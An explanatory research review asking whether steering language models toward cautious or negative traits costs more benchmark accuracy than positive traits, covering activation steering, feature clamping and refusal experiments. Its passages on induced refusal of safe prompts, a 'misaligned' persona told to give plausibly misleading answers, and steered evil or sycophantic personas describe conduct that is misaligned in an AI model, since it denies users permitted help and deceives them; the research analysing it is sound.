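# Whether cautious and negative dispositions cost language models more capability than positive ones

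## What it means to push a disposition and to pay for it in capability

A large language model is a neural network that continues text. Given the text so far, it computes a probability for every token (a word or piece of a word) that could come next. A program picks one, adds it to the text, and repeats the process. Developers first train the network on a very large body of writing, then train it further to act as an assistant. Its default character is how it behaves after this training, before anyone pushes it to behave differently.

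A model's character consists of dispositions, or traits, which are lasting tendencies in how it responds, such as how warm it is or how readily it hedges. Developers can deliberately strengthen or weaken a trait, but this often makes the model somewhat less accurate on unrelated questions. It is less clear whether the loss depends on the trait. Cautious and negative dispositions might reduce accuracy more than positive ones because they overlap more with the internal mechanisms the model uses for knowledge and reasoning. Testing this hypothesis requires carefully defining what counts as pushing a disposition, as a negative disposition and as a loss of capability.

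### Ways to push a trait

As a model processes text, each of its layers turns every token into a long list of numbers, the activations. In Llama 3.1 8B, a small open model from Meta, the list has 4,096 entries, so one can treat it as a point in a space of 4,096 dimensions. Many high-level concepts seem to correspond to directions in that space. To find the direction for a trait, researchers collect responses that show the trait and responses that don't, record the activations at one layer, and subtract one average from the other:

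v = (mean activation with the trait) − (mean activation without it)

Taimeskhanov, Vaiter and Garreau (2026), in *Towards Understanding Steering Strength*, built directions for concepts such as joy, depression and evil from 500 texts that displayed the concept and 500 that did not. For the second set, they either asked the model for the opposite concept or let it write freely from an empty prompt. This choice matters when comparing traits, because a "depression" direction measured against cheerful text differs from one measured against ordinary text.

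Steering adds the direction back in while the model runs:

h′ = h + αv

Here h is the activation and α is the steering strength. A positive α strengthens the trait, and a negative α weakens it or pushes the model towards its opposite. Steering doesn't change the model's weights. A related technique uses a sparse autoencoder, a second network that learns to break activations into many components called features. Researchers can then turn each feature up or down individually.

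The same α can push a model harder for one trait than for another, because the length of v, which comes from the subtraction, can differ between traits. *Forecasting Side Effects of Activation Steering* (Ong, Sim and colleagues, 2026) therefore rescales every direction to length one before applying it. *The Assistant Axis* (Lu, Gallagher and colleagues, 2026) scales its steering vectors to the average size of the activations at the layer.

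Strong steering badly degrades a model's output, whatever the trait. Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, steered Llama 3.1 8B towards 50 behaviours. As they increased the steering strength, the trait peaked at low to moderate strength and then faded, while coherence and relevance fell steadily. Averaged over all trials, the steered answers scored 44.0 out of 100 for relevance, against 78.6 and 82.4 for two models that were only instructed to show the behaviour. Taimeskhanov and colleagues explain that the output collapses because, at very large steering strength α, it depends only on the steering vector v and no longer on the prompt. A model in that state fails any capability test, so comparing traits at that strength can't show which one reduces capability more.

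The simplest alternative is to prompt the model with an instruction such as "you are a suspicious assistant". *AXBENCH* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) tested two of Google's Gemma 2 models and found that prompting beat every other method at getting a concept into an answer that was still fluent and on topic, with fine-tuning second. But a prompted character is shallow. In *Open Character Training* (Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues, 2025), prompted models often went back to sounding like the usual helpful assistant when told to drop any role-play.

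Fine-tuning changes a model's weights, often through an adapter, most commonly LoRA. An adapter leaves each large weight matrix fixed and adds a learned correction, which is the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-64 correction has about 524,000 numbers to learn, compared with 16.8 million in the full matrix.

Character training fine-tunes a model so that a chosen character becomes its default. Maiya and colleagues started from a "constitution" of about ten first-person statements, such as one about using humour even on serious subjects. A teacher model answered prompts with the constitution in its context, the student answered the same prompts without it, and the student was trained to favour the teacher's answers over its own. The student then wrote 10,000 reflections on its own character and 2,000 conversations with itself, and was trained on those too. They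 did this for 11 personas, using rank-64 adapters.

A drop in accuracy is harder to attribute to a disposition when the model was trained into it than when it was steered. Steering moves the model along one known direction, while training moves it towards everything the examples have in common, which may include their length, formatting and factual mistakes. If a model trained to be gloomy gets worse at arithmetic, the cause could be the gloom or any of these other features.

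### Five things that "negative" runs together

People use "negative disposition" for at least five tendencies.

| Tendency | What the model does | Positive traits to set against it |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Caution | hedges, states its uncertainty, checks before acting | initiative, curiosity |
| Refusal | declines the request | willingness to help |
| Suspicion | reads bad intent or a trick into the message | trust |
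| Negative emotion | writes as if anxious, sad or hopeless | joy, optimism, calm |
| Hostility | insults the user, belittles them or works against them | warmth, agreeableness |

Caution and hostility are easy to separate. Maiya and colleagues' sarcastic Llama and their caring Llama both refused when asked where to buy steroids, though the first joked about Arnold Schwarzenegger and the second gently mentioned healthier approaches. Caution and hostility even appear to lie on opposite sides of the default character. Among 240 traits, Lu and colleagues found calm, conscientious and methodical at the same end as the ordinary assistant, and bitter, flippant and mercurial at the other.

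Dispositions also differ in their side effects. Ong and colleagues steered three open models towards one behaviour at a time and had a separate model score the answers on 67 behaviours. On Gemma 3 4B, steering towards detecting harmful intent, which is close to suspicion, shifted 9 other behaviours, while steering towards initiative shifted 36. If anything, this is evidence against the hypothesis that cautious and negative dispositions reduce capability more than positive ones. But the comparison covers only two traits on one small model, and a shift in judged behaviour is not necessarily a loss of capability.

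Personality research offers better-matched pairs because it treats each trait as a scale with two poles. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) labels the poles of the "Big Five" dimensions, such as compassionate and self-interested for agreeableness, and nervous and calm for neuroticism. Even these pairs are not exact opposites inside a model. The directions for outgoing and solitary, extracted separately, have a cosine similarity of −0.843, whereas exact opposites would have −1.

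### What counts as a cost

The capability loss from pushing a trait is the drop in a model's accuracy on tasks unrelated to that trait. This figure means little unless we know how far the trait moved, because a small loss may only mean that the trait did not move. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) treats three measurements as necessary for judging steering: the target behaviour across a range of strengths, the behaviours that should not change, and the general loss of capability.

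Four public tests recur in this literature. They are largely too easy for the leading models, but they can still detect a loss of capability in the small open models that most steering experiments use.

MMLU tests knowledge with four-option questions in 57 subjects. Researchers score it either by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the letters A to D or by letting the model write an answer and checking it. The first method can't register a refusal, while the second counts a refusal as an error. A newly cautious model could therefore lose much of its score under the second method and none under the first, even though it knows as much as before. *Tradeoffs Between Alignment and Helpfulness in Language Models with Steering Methods* (Wolf, Wies and colleagues, 2024) reports similar results from both methods when models were steered, so refusals are unlikely to explain the losses it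 found.

GSM8K consists of school arithmetic word problems that take several steps to solve. A scoring program usually searches the text for the final number, so a change of format can lower a model's score even when its arithmetic is right. According to the textbook, two popular mathematics datasets mark the final answer differently, and training on both can produce a worse model than training on one. A trait that makes a model terse may also lower its GSM8K score just by shortening its working. Ong and colleagues found that a single pattern, roughly a trade-off between elaborate and terse answers, accounts for about 64% of the variation in steering's side effects.

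BIG-Bench Hard (BBH) is a set of 23 reasoning tasks that were difficult for earlier models, such as tracking objects as people swap them. Its average can hide a sharp drop on one task when results on the others hold steady.

TruthfulQA consists of 817 questions for which a common falsehood is a tempting answer. It is a poor test of whether caution reduces capability, because it comes close to measuring caution itself. A more skeptical model might reject more of the falsehoods and score higher without any gain in knowledge.

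Leaked test questions are a problem for all of these. The textbook reports that UltraFeedback, a popular training dataset, overlaps with TruthfulQA. A model that has memorised an answer may still give it after a push has damaged the reasoning the question was meant to test.

### Entanglement

*On the Steering Dimensionality of Refusal in Language Models* (2026) asks that the directions used for steering be "minimally entangled" with general capabilities. One can make that exact. Let L be the model's average loss on the task, where the loss on a question is minus the logarithm of the probability it gives the right answer. Lower is better. Treat L as a function of the activations at the steered layer. For a small push,

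ΔL ≈ α g·v + ½α² vᵀHv

The vector g is the gradient of the loss, which points in the direction where the loss rises fastest. The matrix H describes the curvature of the loss, or how quickly its slope changes in each direction. So g·v is the slope of the loss along the trait direction v, and vᵀHv is how sharply the loss curves upward along v. A trait is cleanly separated from the task when both are near zero, and entangled with it when either is large.

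Suppose a toy layer has only two activations, and the task depends heavily on the first and ignores the second. Let the gradient of the loss be g = (0.1, 0), and let the Hessian H have a 2 in its top left corner and zeros elsewhere. Warmth points along (0, 1) and suspicion along (0.6, 0.8), both of length one. For warmth, g·v and vᵀHv are both zero, so steering doesn't change the loss. For suspicion, g·v = 0.06 and vᵀHv = 2 × 0.6² = 0.72, so steering with strength α changes the loss by ΔL ≈ 0.06α + 0.36α².

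| Strength α towards suspicion | Slope term | Curvature term | Change in loss | Probability of the right answer |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.5 | 0.03 | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.71 |
| 1 | 0.06 | 0.36 | 0.42 | 0.53 |
| 2 | 0.12 | 1.44 | 1.56 | 0.17 |
| −1 | −0.06 | 0.36 | 0.30 | 0.59 |

The labels are arbitrary, and swapping them would make warmth the expensive trait. But the arithmetic has some consequences for real experiments.

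Doubling the push nearly quadruples the capability loss. If the subtraction happened to produce a suspicion vector twice as long as the other trait's, a researcher who used α = 1 for both traits would report a loss of 1.56 for suspicion, when an equal push would give 0.42.

The two directions have a cosine similarity of 0.8, yet pushing the model along one leaves its capability intact while pushing it along the other reduces capability considerably. Similarity between directions is therefore a poor guide to what a push will do. Ong and colleagues found much the same for side effects on behaviour, where the best similarity measure they tried explained at most 23% of the variation.

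The row for α = −1 matters most for the hypothesis. The curvature term is the same for v and −v, so it contributes equally to the capability loss at both poles of a trait. If pushing a model towards hostility reduces capability more than pushing it equally far towards warmth, the difference has to come from the slope, from poles that aren't mirror images, or from pushes too large for the approximation to hold.

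Taimeskhanov and colleagues proved that the slope is zero in an idealised, perfectly trained model, where the loss on the training data grows with α² alone. If a small step in some direction still lowered the loss, training would not have finished. They also tested eleven real language models on a million tokens of web text and saw the same U-shape around α = 0 for negative concepts such as depression and positive ones such as joy. There could still be a slope on benchmarks such as MMLU or GSM8K, because they differ from the training data.

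Wolf and colleagues had earlier derived a similar law in a different way. In their theory, the trait grows in proportion to the strength of the push, while the probability of a correct answer falls with the square of that strength. MMLU results on Llama 2 13B roughly followed that curve. A gentle enough push therefore reduces capability very little for almost any trait, so a study that uses only gentle pushes may find no difference between traits even if one exists. The derivation also assumes that a push acts as random noise on the candidate answers to an unrelated question, but according to the entanglement hypothesis, pushes toward negative traits do not act this way.

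Two further results suggest that direction does matter. In *Minimizing Collateral Damage in Activation Steering*, Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) score a push with vᵀHv, but replace H with a matrix that records which directions the model's activations ordinarily use. On Qwen2.5-14B, an open model from Alibaba, accuracy on six benchmarks fell as that score rose, with correlations stronger than −0.9. Some of this correlation must come from the size of the push, since a bigger push in any direction raises the score.

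*The Sharp Directions Are Against You* (Azizi, Fayyazi and colleagues, 2026) estimated curvature in three models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. The most curved direction found was between 50 and 3,727 times as curved as the least, depending on the model, layer and behaviour. The paper measured loss on the behaviour being steered, such as refusal or positive sentiment, and not on an unrelated task. The result therefore makes it plausible that some traits reduce capability much more than others, but doesn't show which ones. A direct test would compute g and H on MMLU or GSM8K and compare cautious and warm directions of equal length.

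### The hypothesis and its rivals

If an experiment finds that a negative trait reduced accuracy more than a positive one did, at least five explanations are possible, and more than one may be correct.

- The negative direction overlaps with what the model uses to know and reason, so that the push damages those abilities themselves (this is the entanglement hypothesis).
- The model still has the answer and withholds it, by refusing or by hedging until the scorer finds nothing to mark as correct.
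- The examples that taught the negative trait were shorter, sloppier or differently formatted than those for the positive trait, and the model learned that along with the trait.
- The model has taken on a character that answers wrongly on purpose, as Maiya and colleagues' "misaligned" persona may do, since its constitution calls for plausible advice that misleads.
- The negative trait lies further from the default character, so reaching it takes a bigger push, and bigger pushes cost more in any direction.

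## How distance from the default character affects the comparison

Developers train chat models to be warm, calm and helpful. A push towards warmth therefore starts near the top of the scale, while a push towards suspicion or anger starts near the bottom. If both pushes succeed, the suspicious model moves much further from its default character than the warm one. That extra distance could explain a larger loss of accuracy without any entanglement.

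### Why equal strength is not an equal push

The same steering strength α pushes harder for some traits than for others because trait directions differ in length. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2026) traces this to cancellation. Each pair of contrasting examples yields a difference in activations, and the trait direction is the average of these differences. The differences are about equally long whatever the behaviour. Their average is just as long if they all point the same way, but shorter if they point in different directions, because they partly cancel out. For example, two differences of length 1 at right angles to each other average to a vector of length 0.71. So a trait that appears in many different ways tends to have a short direction, and α = 1 then pushes the model less.

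Activations also vary in size from layer to layer and from model to model, so a push of a given length can be large in one place and small in another. Raj (2026), in *How Far Can You Steer?*, corrects for both problems. Raj rescales all the trait directions at a layer to their average length, m, and expresses the push as a fraction of r, the average length of the unsteered activations there:

η = |α| m / r

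At η = 0.2, the push is a fifth as long as a typical activation. Two pushes with the same η have the same relative length, but they may change the model's behaviour by very different amounts.

### Which traits have room to grow

A trait's headroom is the gap between its score in the default character and the top of the scale. Zeng, Emami and Choi (2026), in *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist*, audited 53 traits in two open models, Alibaba's Qwen3-8B and OpenAI's gpt-oss-20b. Nineteen were general traits, such as angry, optimistic and sarcastic, and the rest were specific to jobs, such as therapist or primary school teacher. For each trait, they built a steering direction, applied it at strengths from 0 to 2.5, and had a language model score how strongly the answers showed the trait, from 0 to 100. They called a trait natural if it scored at least 70 without steering and gained no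 more than 10 points with it, and steerable if it started below 70 and gained at least 10.

In Qwen3-8B, 16 of the 19 general traits were steerable and 3 were natural. Angry, apathetic, neurotic, hyperbolic and sycophantic had some of the largest gains at their best layer. Averaged over layers, impoliteness rose by 40.8 points, while respectfulness, which the model already showed, fell by 1.6. Traits that suit an assistant had the least room to increase. All nine traits that Zeng and colleagues chose for AI agents, such as goal-oriented and ethical, were natural in both models.

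However, headroom doesn't divide neatly between positive and negative traits. Hyperbole had the largest average gain in both models, followed in gpt-oss-20b by creative playfulness. Among the cautious traits, epistemic humility, which here means stating uncertainty and readily correcting oneself, was natural in both models, but a therapist's excessive readiness to refer patients elsewhere was not. If steering towards epistemic humility reduced capability, unfamiliarity would be a poor explanation.

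The audit included no capability tests, so it shows how far traits can move but not how much capability a model loses when they do. The scoring model, gpt-oss-20b, graded its own answers as well as Qwen's.

In *PERSONA*, Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B at a single layer towards both poles of each Big Five trait, and GPT-4.1-mini scored the answers from 0 to 100. The table shows seven of the ten poles.

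| Trait | Default | α = 1 | α = 2 | Gain at α = 1 |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Dependable | 93.5 | 93.7 | 92.7 | +0.2 |
| Calm | 96.1 | 96.6 | 95.5 | +0.5 |
| Compassionate | 90.8 | 95.9 | 97.1 | +5.1 |
| Outgoing | 45.4 | 85.0 | 97.7 | +39.6 |
| Self-interested | 7.7 | 12.6 | 20.8 | +4.9 |
| Nervous | 13.0 | 45.6 | 96.8 | +32.6 |
| Careless | 2.8 | 83.8 | 96.2 | +81.0 |

Compassion and self-interest rose by almost the same amount, though compassion could have risen by only 9 points and self-interest by 92. Feng and colleagues attribute the small rise in self-interest to safety training. But when they applied their method to Llama-3-8B and used a different set of questions, the model scored 4.75 out of 5 for antagonism, their other term for self-interest. The small rise may therefore be specific to one model or one test.

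"Distance from the default" can refer to how far steering moves the model's activations or how far it moves the trait score, and the activations can move with almost no change in the score. Adding the calm direction raised the calm score only from 96.1 to 96.6, while subtracting it lowered the score to 54.8. The activations at the steered layer moved equally far in both cases.

### Cost per unit of trait

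One way to allow for headroom is to divide the loss of accuracy by the amount of trait gained:

cost per unit = (accuracy before − accuracy after) / (trait score after − trait score before)

In an invented example, steering raises a model's cheerfulness from 70 to 90 and lowers its accuracy by 2 points. Steering the same model towards suspicion raises that trait from 5 to 60 and lowers accuracy by 6 points. The accuracy loss per point of trait change is nearly the same, at 2/20 = 0.10 for cheerfulness and 6/55 = 0.11 for suspicion. The total loss is three times as large for suspicion mainly because steering moved that trait further from its default.

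This calculation assumes that each additional point of a trait lowers accuracy by the same amount. If the loss instead grows with the square of the distance, a push of 55 points lowers accuracy (55/20)² ≈ 7.6 times as much as a push of 20, even without any special entanglement. Cheerfulness lowered accuracy by 2 points, so suspicion should lower it by about 15. The 6-point loss in the example would then be smaller than suspicion's distance predicts. If suspicion did lower accuracy by 15 points, its loss per unit of distance would be 0.27, nearly three times the figure for cheerfulness, even though distance alone explained the difference.

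The square law that Taimeskhanov's and Wolf's groups derived relates capability loss to steering strength, not to the trait score. Taimeskhanov and colleagues found that as strength increases, a concept's presence in the output mostly follows an S-shaped curve, rising slowly, then quickly, then levelling off. In the table above, carelessness gained 81.0 points between α = 0 and α = 1, but only 12.4 more between α = 1 and α = 2. Under a square law, the second step reduces capability three times as much as the first, since 2² − 1² = 3, so each of the last 12.4 points would reduce capability about 20 times as much as each of the first 81. Nervousness levels off later, gaining 32.6 points and then 51.2, so each of its later points would reduce capability only about twice as much as each earlier one. A study that steers every trait as far as it will go therefore puts traits that level off early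 at a disadvantage.

The ratio of accuracy lost to trait gained is also useless for a trait with little room to rise. If steering towards calm lowered accuracy by half a point and raised the trait by half a point, the ratio would be 1.0, ten times the figure for cheerfulness. Dependability fell slightly at α = 2, so any loss of accuracy there would make the ratio negative.

Comparing pushes of equal η avoids these problems and better separates the two explanations. If only the size of the push matters, positive and negative traits should lower accuracy equally at the same η, and negative traits would lower it more only when researchers push harder to reach a given score. If negative traits are entangled with ability, they should lower accuracy more even at the same η.

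Raj provides some evidence that the size of the push matters a great deal. Raj steered four models of 7 to 8 billion parameters towards and away from seven behaviours, including sycophancy, refusal and survival instinct. Steering increased perplexity, a measure of how badly a model predicts text, by an average of 6.6% on Wikipedia articles. The rank correlation between η and the underlying prediction loss was 0.82. The direction of the push could also matter, and the seven behaviours don't include warmth, suspicion or anxiety.

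### What happens far from the default

As steering strength increases, a trait's expression rises and then falls. Bas and Novak found that personality traits and misaligned behaviours such as deception peaked lower and faded earlier than stock characters such as pirates. The personality traits included agreeableness and openness, so this result doesn't separate negative traits from positive ones.

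Comparing traits at equal scores can mislead because of the inverted U. A trait can reach the same score at two strengths, one before the peak and one after it, and the higher strength damages the text far more. The location of the peak also depends on the data. For a vegan persona, Bas and Novak found that directions built from few examples peaked at lower strengths than those built from many. A trait could therefore look fragile only because its examples were fewer or poorer.

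In *Steering at the Source*, Izawa, Minegishi and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen2.5-7B and Llama 3.1 8B towards and away from six personas: evil, sycophantic, hallucinating, humorous, passionate and "loser" (chronically helpless). They used GPT-4.1-mini to score the coherence of each answer. For all six personas, coherence collapsed sooner and more steeply when the researchers amplified the persona than when they suppressed it. Humour and passion are hardly negative traits, so distance from the default character fits the pattern better than negativity does. Amplifying any of these personas moves a model away from its usual way of writing, while suppressing one mostly brings it back.

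Standard tests did not detect the collapse in coherence. MMLU scores stayed within 0.5% for every persona except the hallucinating one, even at steering strengths that made the text incoherent. Izawa and colleagues also measured the perplexity of the steered text under the unsteered model and found no clear relation to coherence. Scores on IFEval, a test of following precise instructions, fell modestly, but coherence had already collapsed at weaker steering. MMLU scores probably held up because a multiple-choice answer can be as short as one letter, whereas in a long answer the model continues from every distorted token it has already written.

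Testing different tasks can therefore reverse the conclusion about a trait. For each behaviour, Raj picked the steering strength that changed it most while keeping losses on MMLU and two other multiple-choice tests within 3 points. At those settings, accuracy on GSM8K still fell by 10.24 points on average. The GSM8K sample had only 64 questions, and the drop was statistically clear in just 14 of 56 conditions, so the average is more reliable than the figure for any one behaviour. Feng and colleagues also report almost unchanged MMLU scores in three models, but their system set the steering strengths for each prompt and kept them near zero on MMLU, so the result is weak evidence of how much a strong trait would reduce capability.

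Some of the damage from steering comes from where it is applied in the model. Izawa and colleagues found that three attention heads, components that move information between tokens, played a large part in producing a persona. When they steered only those heads in Qwen2.5-7B, the average humour score they could reach while keeping coherence at 80 or above rose from 17.8 to 60.7. Part of the capability loss measured with ordinary steering may therefore come from the method.

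In the same experiment, steering the three heads to amplify the evil, sycophantic and hallucinating personas sometimes lowered MMLU and IFEval scores more than ordinary steering did. The researchers infer that harmful behaviour partly shares mechanisms with factual reasoning and instruction following. That is plausible for evil, but a hallucinating persona makes up facts by definition, and sycophancy is closer to excessive warmth than to suspicion or anxiety.

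### Failing to play a villain

A model can do badly in a negative role without losing any ability. In *Too Good to be Bad*, Yi, Jiang and colleagues (2025) prompted leading models of the time to play 800 fictional characters, 200 at each of four moral levels. A judge model deducted points wherever the performance departed from the character's listed traits. The average fidelity score fell from 3.21 for moral paragons to 2.62 for villains, with the steepest drop between flawed but good characters and egoists. The average penalty was 3.41 for negative traits, 3.23 for neutral ones and 3.16 for positive ones.

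These penalties measure how well a model plays a character. In one scene, Claude Opus 4.1 had to play two scheming rulers trying to outwit each other, and it turned their exchange into a shouting match. That portrays manipulation poorly, but it doesn't show whether the model could still do arithmetic. General ability also didn't predict how well a model played villains. GLM-4.6 came first at playing villains but tenth in a public ranking of chat models. The reasoning version of Claude Opus 4.1 shared first place in that ranking and came fourteenth at playing villains.

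The split between positive and negative traits is a rough measure even of acting. Loyal characters received higher penalties than manipulative ones at all three moral levels where both appeared.

A model that portrays its assigned trait poorly can still distort a capability comparison. If a model told to be manipulative stays helpful, its accuracy will stay high and manipulation will seem not to reduce it. If the model becomes crudely aggressive instead, as Yi and colleagues often saw, any loss of accuracy comes from the aggression. Researchers therefore need to check which trait the model showed before they measure that trait's effect on accuracy.

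### Controls for a fair test

A fair test would match traits by how much their scores rise, using pairs in which both scores can rise by similar amounts. In Qwen2.5-7B, outgoing and nervous are a reasonable pair, since the same α raised their scores by 39.6 and 32.6 points, but calm and nervous are not, because calm has no room to rise. Reporting accuracy at several strengths, together with η, would show whether a difference between two traits holds at all of them or appears only after one trait has passed its peak.

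The test also needs random directions of the same length as the trait directions. Raj used these to check that the effect was specific to the trait directions. The trait directions shifted the probability of the target answer by 12.4 percentage points on average, and the random ones shifted it by about 0.1. The same comparison for accuracy would show whether suspicion lowers accuracy more than a random direction of equal length does.

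Random directions are a lenient standard for that purpose. They spread across thousands of dimensions that the model may hardly use, and Nguyen and colleagues found larger losses from pushes along the directions that activations ordinarily occupy. Raj also used a stricter control, which keeps the original pairs of examples but swaps the "with trait" and "without trait" labels at random. The resulting direction still reflects the examples' topics and wording but no longer tracks the trait. Raj's third control is less suitable here because it adjusts random directions until they disturb the model's predictions on unrelated prompts as much as the trait direction does. This would cancel out much of the capability loss that the test is meant to measure.

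Experimenters should both add and subtract each direction. Izawa and colleagues found that amplifying humour does more damage than suppressing it, so a similar imbalance for suspicion would not be surprising. It would support the entanglement hypothesis only if it exceeded the imbalance for positive traits at the same η.

Researchers should measure both the trait and the accuracy in open-ended answers as well as multiple-choice ones. If the trait gain comes from multiple-choice questions and the accuracy loss from written answers, dividing one by the other combines two different behaviours. Raj's sycophancy direction worked in both formats. In free text, a judge scored sycophancy at 1.35 out of 4 when Raj subtracted the direction, 2.29 without steering and 2.77 when Raj added it. But adding and subtracting the hallucination direction both raised the judge's score, from 1.86 to about 2.08.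 In 12 of 288 free-text comparisons, all of them with Llama 3.1 8B, at least one answer ran to 4,096 tokens without ending, a failure that multiple-choice questions with two options can't reveal.

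## Turning up refusal inside the model

The strongest evidence that a cautious disposition can reduce a model's capability comes from refusal. In *Steering Language Model Refusal with Sparse Autoencoders*, O'Brien, Majercak and colleagues (2024) made Phi-3 Mini, a small chat model from Microsoft, refuse more often by turning up a single sparse autoencoder feature. The model's accuracy fell by almost half on MMLU and by more than half on GSM8K, although the researchers found no refusals among its answers. In the abstract, they suggest that refusal may be "more deeply entangled" with general capabilities than researchers had thought, but a control experiment later in the paper points to another cause.

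### Finding one feature and holding it up

O'Brien and colleagues trained their autoencoder on the activations after the sixth of Phi-3 Mini's 32 layers. The autoencoder has 24,576 features, 32 of which are active on any one token. To find the features that matter for refusal, they asked the model to write a manual for making a Molotov cocktail. It refused, and 52 features were active on at least two tokens of the refusal.

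A feature can be active during a refusal without causing it, since it might respond to weapons or to formal English. So the researchers held each of the 52 features at a high value, one at a time, while the model answered 250 random prompts from WildGuard, a collection of safe and unsafe requests. Some of the unsafe requests are disguised as role play or hypothetical questions. Without steering, Phi-3 Mini refused 57.5% of the unsafe prompts. Thirty-nine of the 52 features lowered that rate. Feature 22373 raised it the most, to 97%, followed by feature 20528, at 84%.

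Researchers call this clamping. The autoencoder's encoder turns an activation h into a list of feature values z. The experimenter replaces the value of one feature, zᵢ, with a constant c, and the decoder turns the list back into an activation. O'Brien and colleagues then add back whatever part of h the autoencoder had failed to capture. Everything cancels except the change to the one feature:

h′ = h + (c − zᵢ) dᵢ

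Here dᵢ is the feature's direction, a vector of length one. Clamping is therefore ordinary steering with a strength, c − zᵢ, that varies from token to token. When the feature is inactive, zᵢ is zero and the strength is c, but when the model is already refusing, zᵢ is higher and the strength is lower. Clamping therefore steers most strongly on text unrelated to refusal, such as most exam questions.

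### What the model lost

In the main tests, the researchers held feature 22373 at 10 and at 12. For comparison, they tried a system prompt (a standing instruction placed before the conversation) telling the model not to generate harmful content. They also tried attention steering, which makes 64 chosen attention heads give that instruction more weight. All results are percentages.

| Condition | Unsafe prompts refused | Safe prompts refused | MMLU | GSM8K |
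| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Unsteered | 58.3 | 6.0 | 68.8 | 82.5 |
| Safety system prompt | 69.5 | 18.1 | 68.0 | 83.5 |
| Attention steering | 91.6 | 56.4 | 56.3 | 69.1 |
| Feature 22373 at 10 | 90.7 | 40.6 | 58.6 | 70.0 |
| Feature 22373 at 12 | 96.0 | 68.4 | 36.0 | 35.6 |
| Feature 20528 at 12 | 79.1 | 19.5 | 57.5 | 76.9 |

Clamping feature 22373 at 12 also lowered the model's TruthfulQA score from 65.0% to 53.8%, even though a more sceptical model might do better on that benchmark. The autoencoder itself did little harm. With it in place and no feature clamped, the model scored 66.5% on MMLU and 85.7% on GSM8K.

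The system prompt raised Phi-3 Mini's refusal rate by 11 points and lowered its MMLU score by less than one, so a model can become more inclined to refuse without becoming much less able. A clamp of 10 raised refusal much more, by 32 points, but gentler steering also has little effect on capability. When O'Brien and colleagues repeated the experiment on Llama 3.1 8B, a mild clamp on one refusal feature raised refusal from 59.8% to 72.8%, about as much as the system prompt had for Phi-3 Mini. MMLU fell by 2.4 points and GSM8K rose by 2.6.

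The loss then grows much faster than the push. Going from 10 to 12 makes the push 1.2 times as long, so if the loss grew with the square of the push, it would be 1.44 times as large. Instead, the loss on MMLU more than tripled, from 10.2 points to 32.8, and the loss on GSM8K rose from 12.5 points to 46.9. Refusal of unsafe prompts rose by only 5 points. The drop is even sharper in Llama 3.1 8B, where raising the clamp on the same refusal feature from 2.5 to 3 added 2 points of refusal and cut the GSM8K score from 60.7% to 7.1%. The headline figures for Phi-3 Mini at 12 therefore describe a model that is already breaking down, and the figures at 10 are a better guide to how much turning up refusal reduces capability.

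Attention steering offers some support for entanglement. It works quite differently from the clamp, yet it reached about the same refusal rate as the clamp at 10 and reduced accuracy by about the same amount. Steering only heads that barely affected a separate multiple-choice test left benchmark scores almost unchanged, but refusal also hardly rose, from 69.5% to 70.8%. The heads that produce refusal may also do other work, or some heads may matter more than others for everything, which would have nothing to do with refusal in particular.

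The two refusal features also affected capability differently. Feature 20528 at 12 and feature 22373 at 10 lowered MMLU scores by similar amounts, 11.3 and 10.2 points, but they lowered GSM8K scores by 5.6 and 12.5 points. Feature 22373 did raise refusal more, but if that explained its larger effect on GSM8K, it should have lowered MMLU more as well. At least part of the loss seems to come from the particular direction rather than from refusal itself.

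No benchmark answer was a refusal, so withheld answers can't explain the drop, but the drop doesn't show that the model lost its knowledge. On MMLU, the steered model chose the letter C far more often than any other, although the correct answers are spread almost evenly over the four letters. This bias lowers the score even on questions the model could still have answered correctly. On GSM8K, the prompt encourages the model to show its working, yet both steered answers printed in the paper are bare numbers. One gives 270 as the number of empty flats in a building with only 120 flats. Two examples prove little, but if the steered model often skipped its working, that explains part of the drop in its arithmetic score.

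The subject scores also suggest that clamping didn't simply wipe out stored facts. Accuracy on high school world history fell from 81.4% to 27.0%, barely above the 25% expected from guessing, while accuracy on miscellaneous trivia fell from 79.6% to 57.1%. If the model had lost stored facts, trivia should have suffered at least as badly. Question length may explain part of the gap, since MMLU's history questions usually quote a long passage and the trivia questions are a line or two. But length can't fully explain the drops, because marketing questions are short and accuracy on them fell by 48 points.

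### A philosophy feature did as much damage

O'Brien and colleagues tested whether strongly turning up any feature would have the same effect. They chose feature 216, which makes Phi-3 Mini talk about Western philosophy. It had been among the 52 candidates from the Molotov refusal, but in the screening it lowered refusal of unsafe prompts to 34%. With it turned up, the model brought up Kant when asked about cancelling a phone subscription and credited the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles to Alan Turing. Its benchmark accuracy also fell, sometimes by more than with the refusal feature. The researchers conclude that the losses reflect a general limitation of feature steering and are not clearly due to a trade-off between safety and capability.

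This is close to the comparison needed to test the entanglement hypothesis. Both features act at the same layer and both directions have length one, so where neither feature is active, clamping them to the same value shifts the activations by the same relative length η. Clamping the refusal feature did not reduce capability unusually much, so the paper's own control weakens the interpretation in its abstract.

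But the philosophy feature is only one control, and a model that turns every question into philosophy will get exam questions wrong for that reason alone. Clamping a few hundred randomly chosen features would show where refusal ranks among them. Refusal could still lower scores more than a typical feature does and less than the philosophy feature does.

A second experiment with features unrelated to refusal supports the same conclusion. *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?* (2026) separately amplified the three features of Google's Gemma 3 12B most associated with reasoning. Accuracy on GPQA, a set of graduate-level science questions, fell from 37.9% to 13.6%, 20.2% and 33.3%. On competition mathematics, two of the features lowered accuracy and one left it unchanged. The test was small. Some of the GPQA answers were probably also malformed, since 13.6% is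 worse than guessing on four-option questions. Still, the results show that amplifying a feature can damage reasoning when no cautious disposition is involved.

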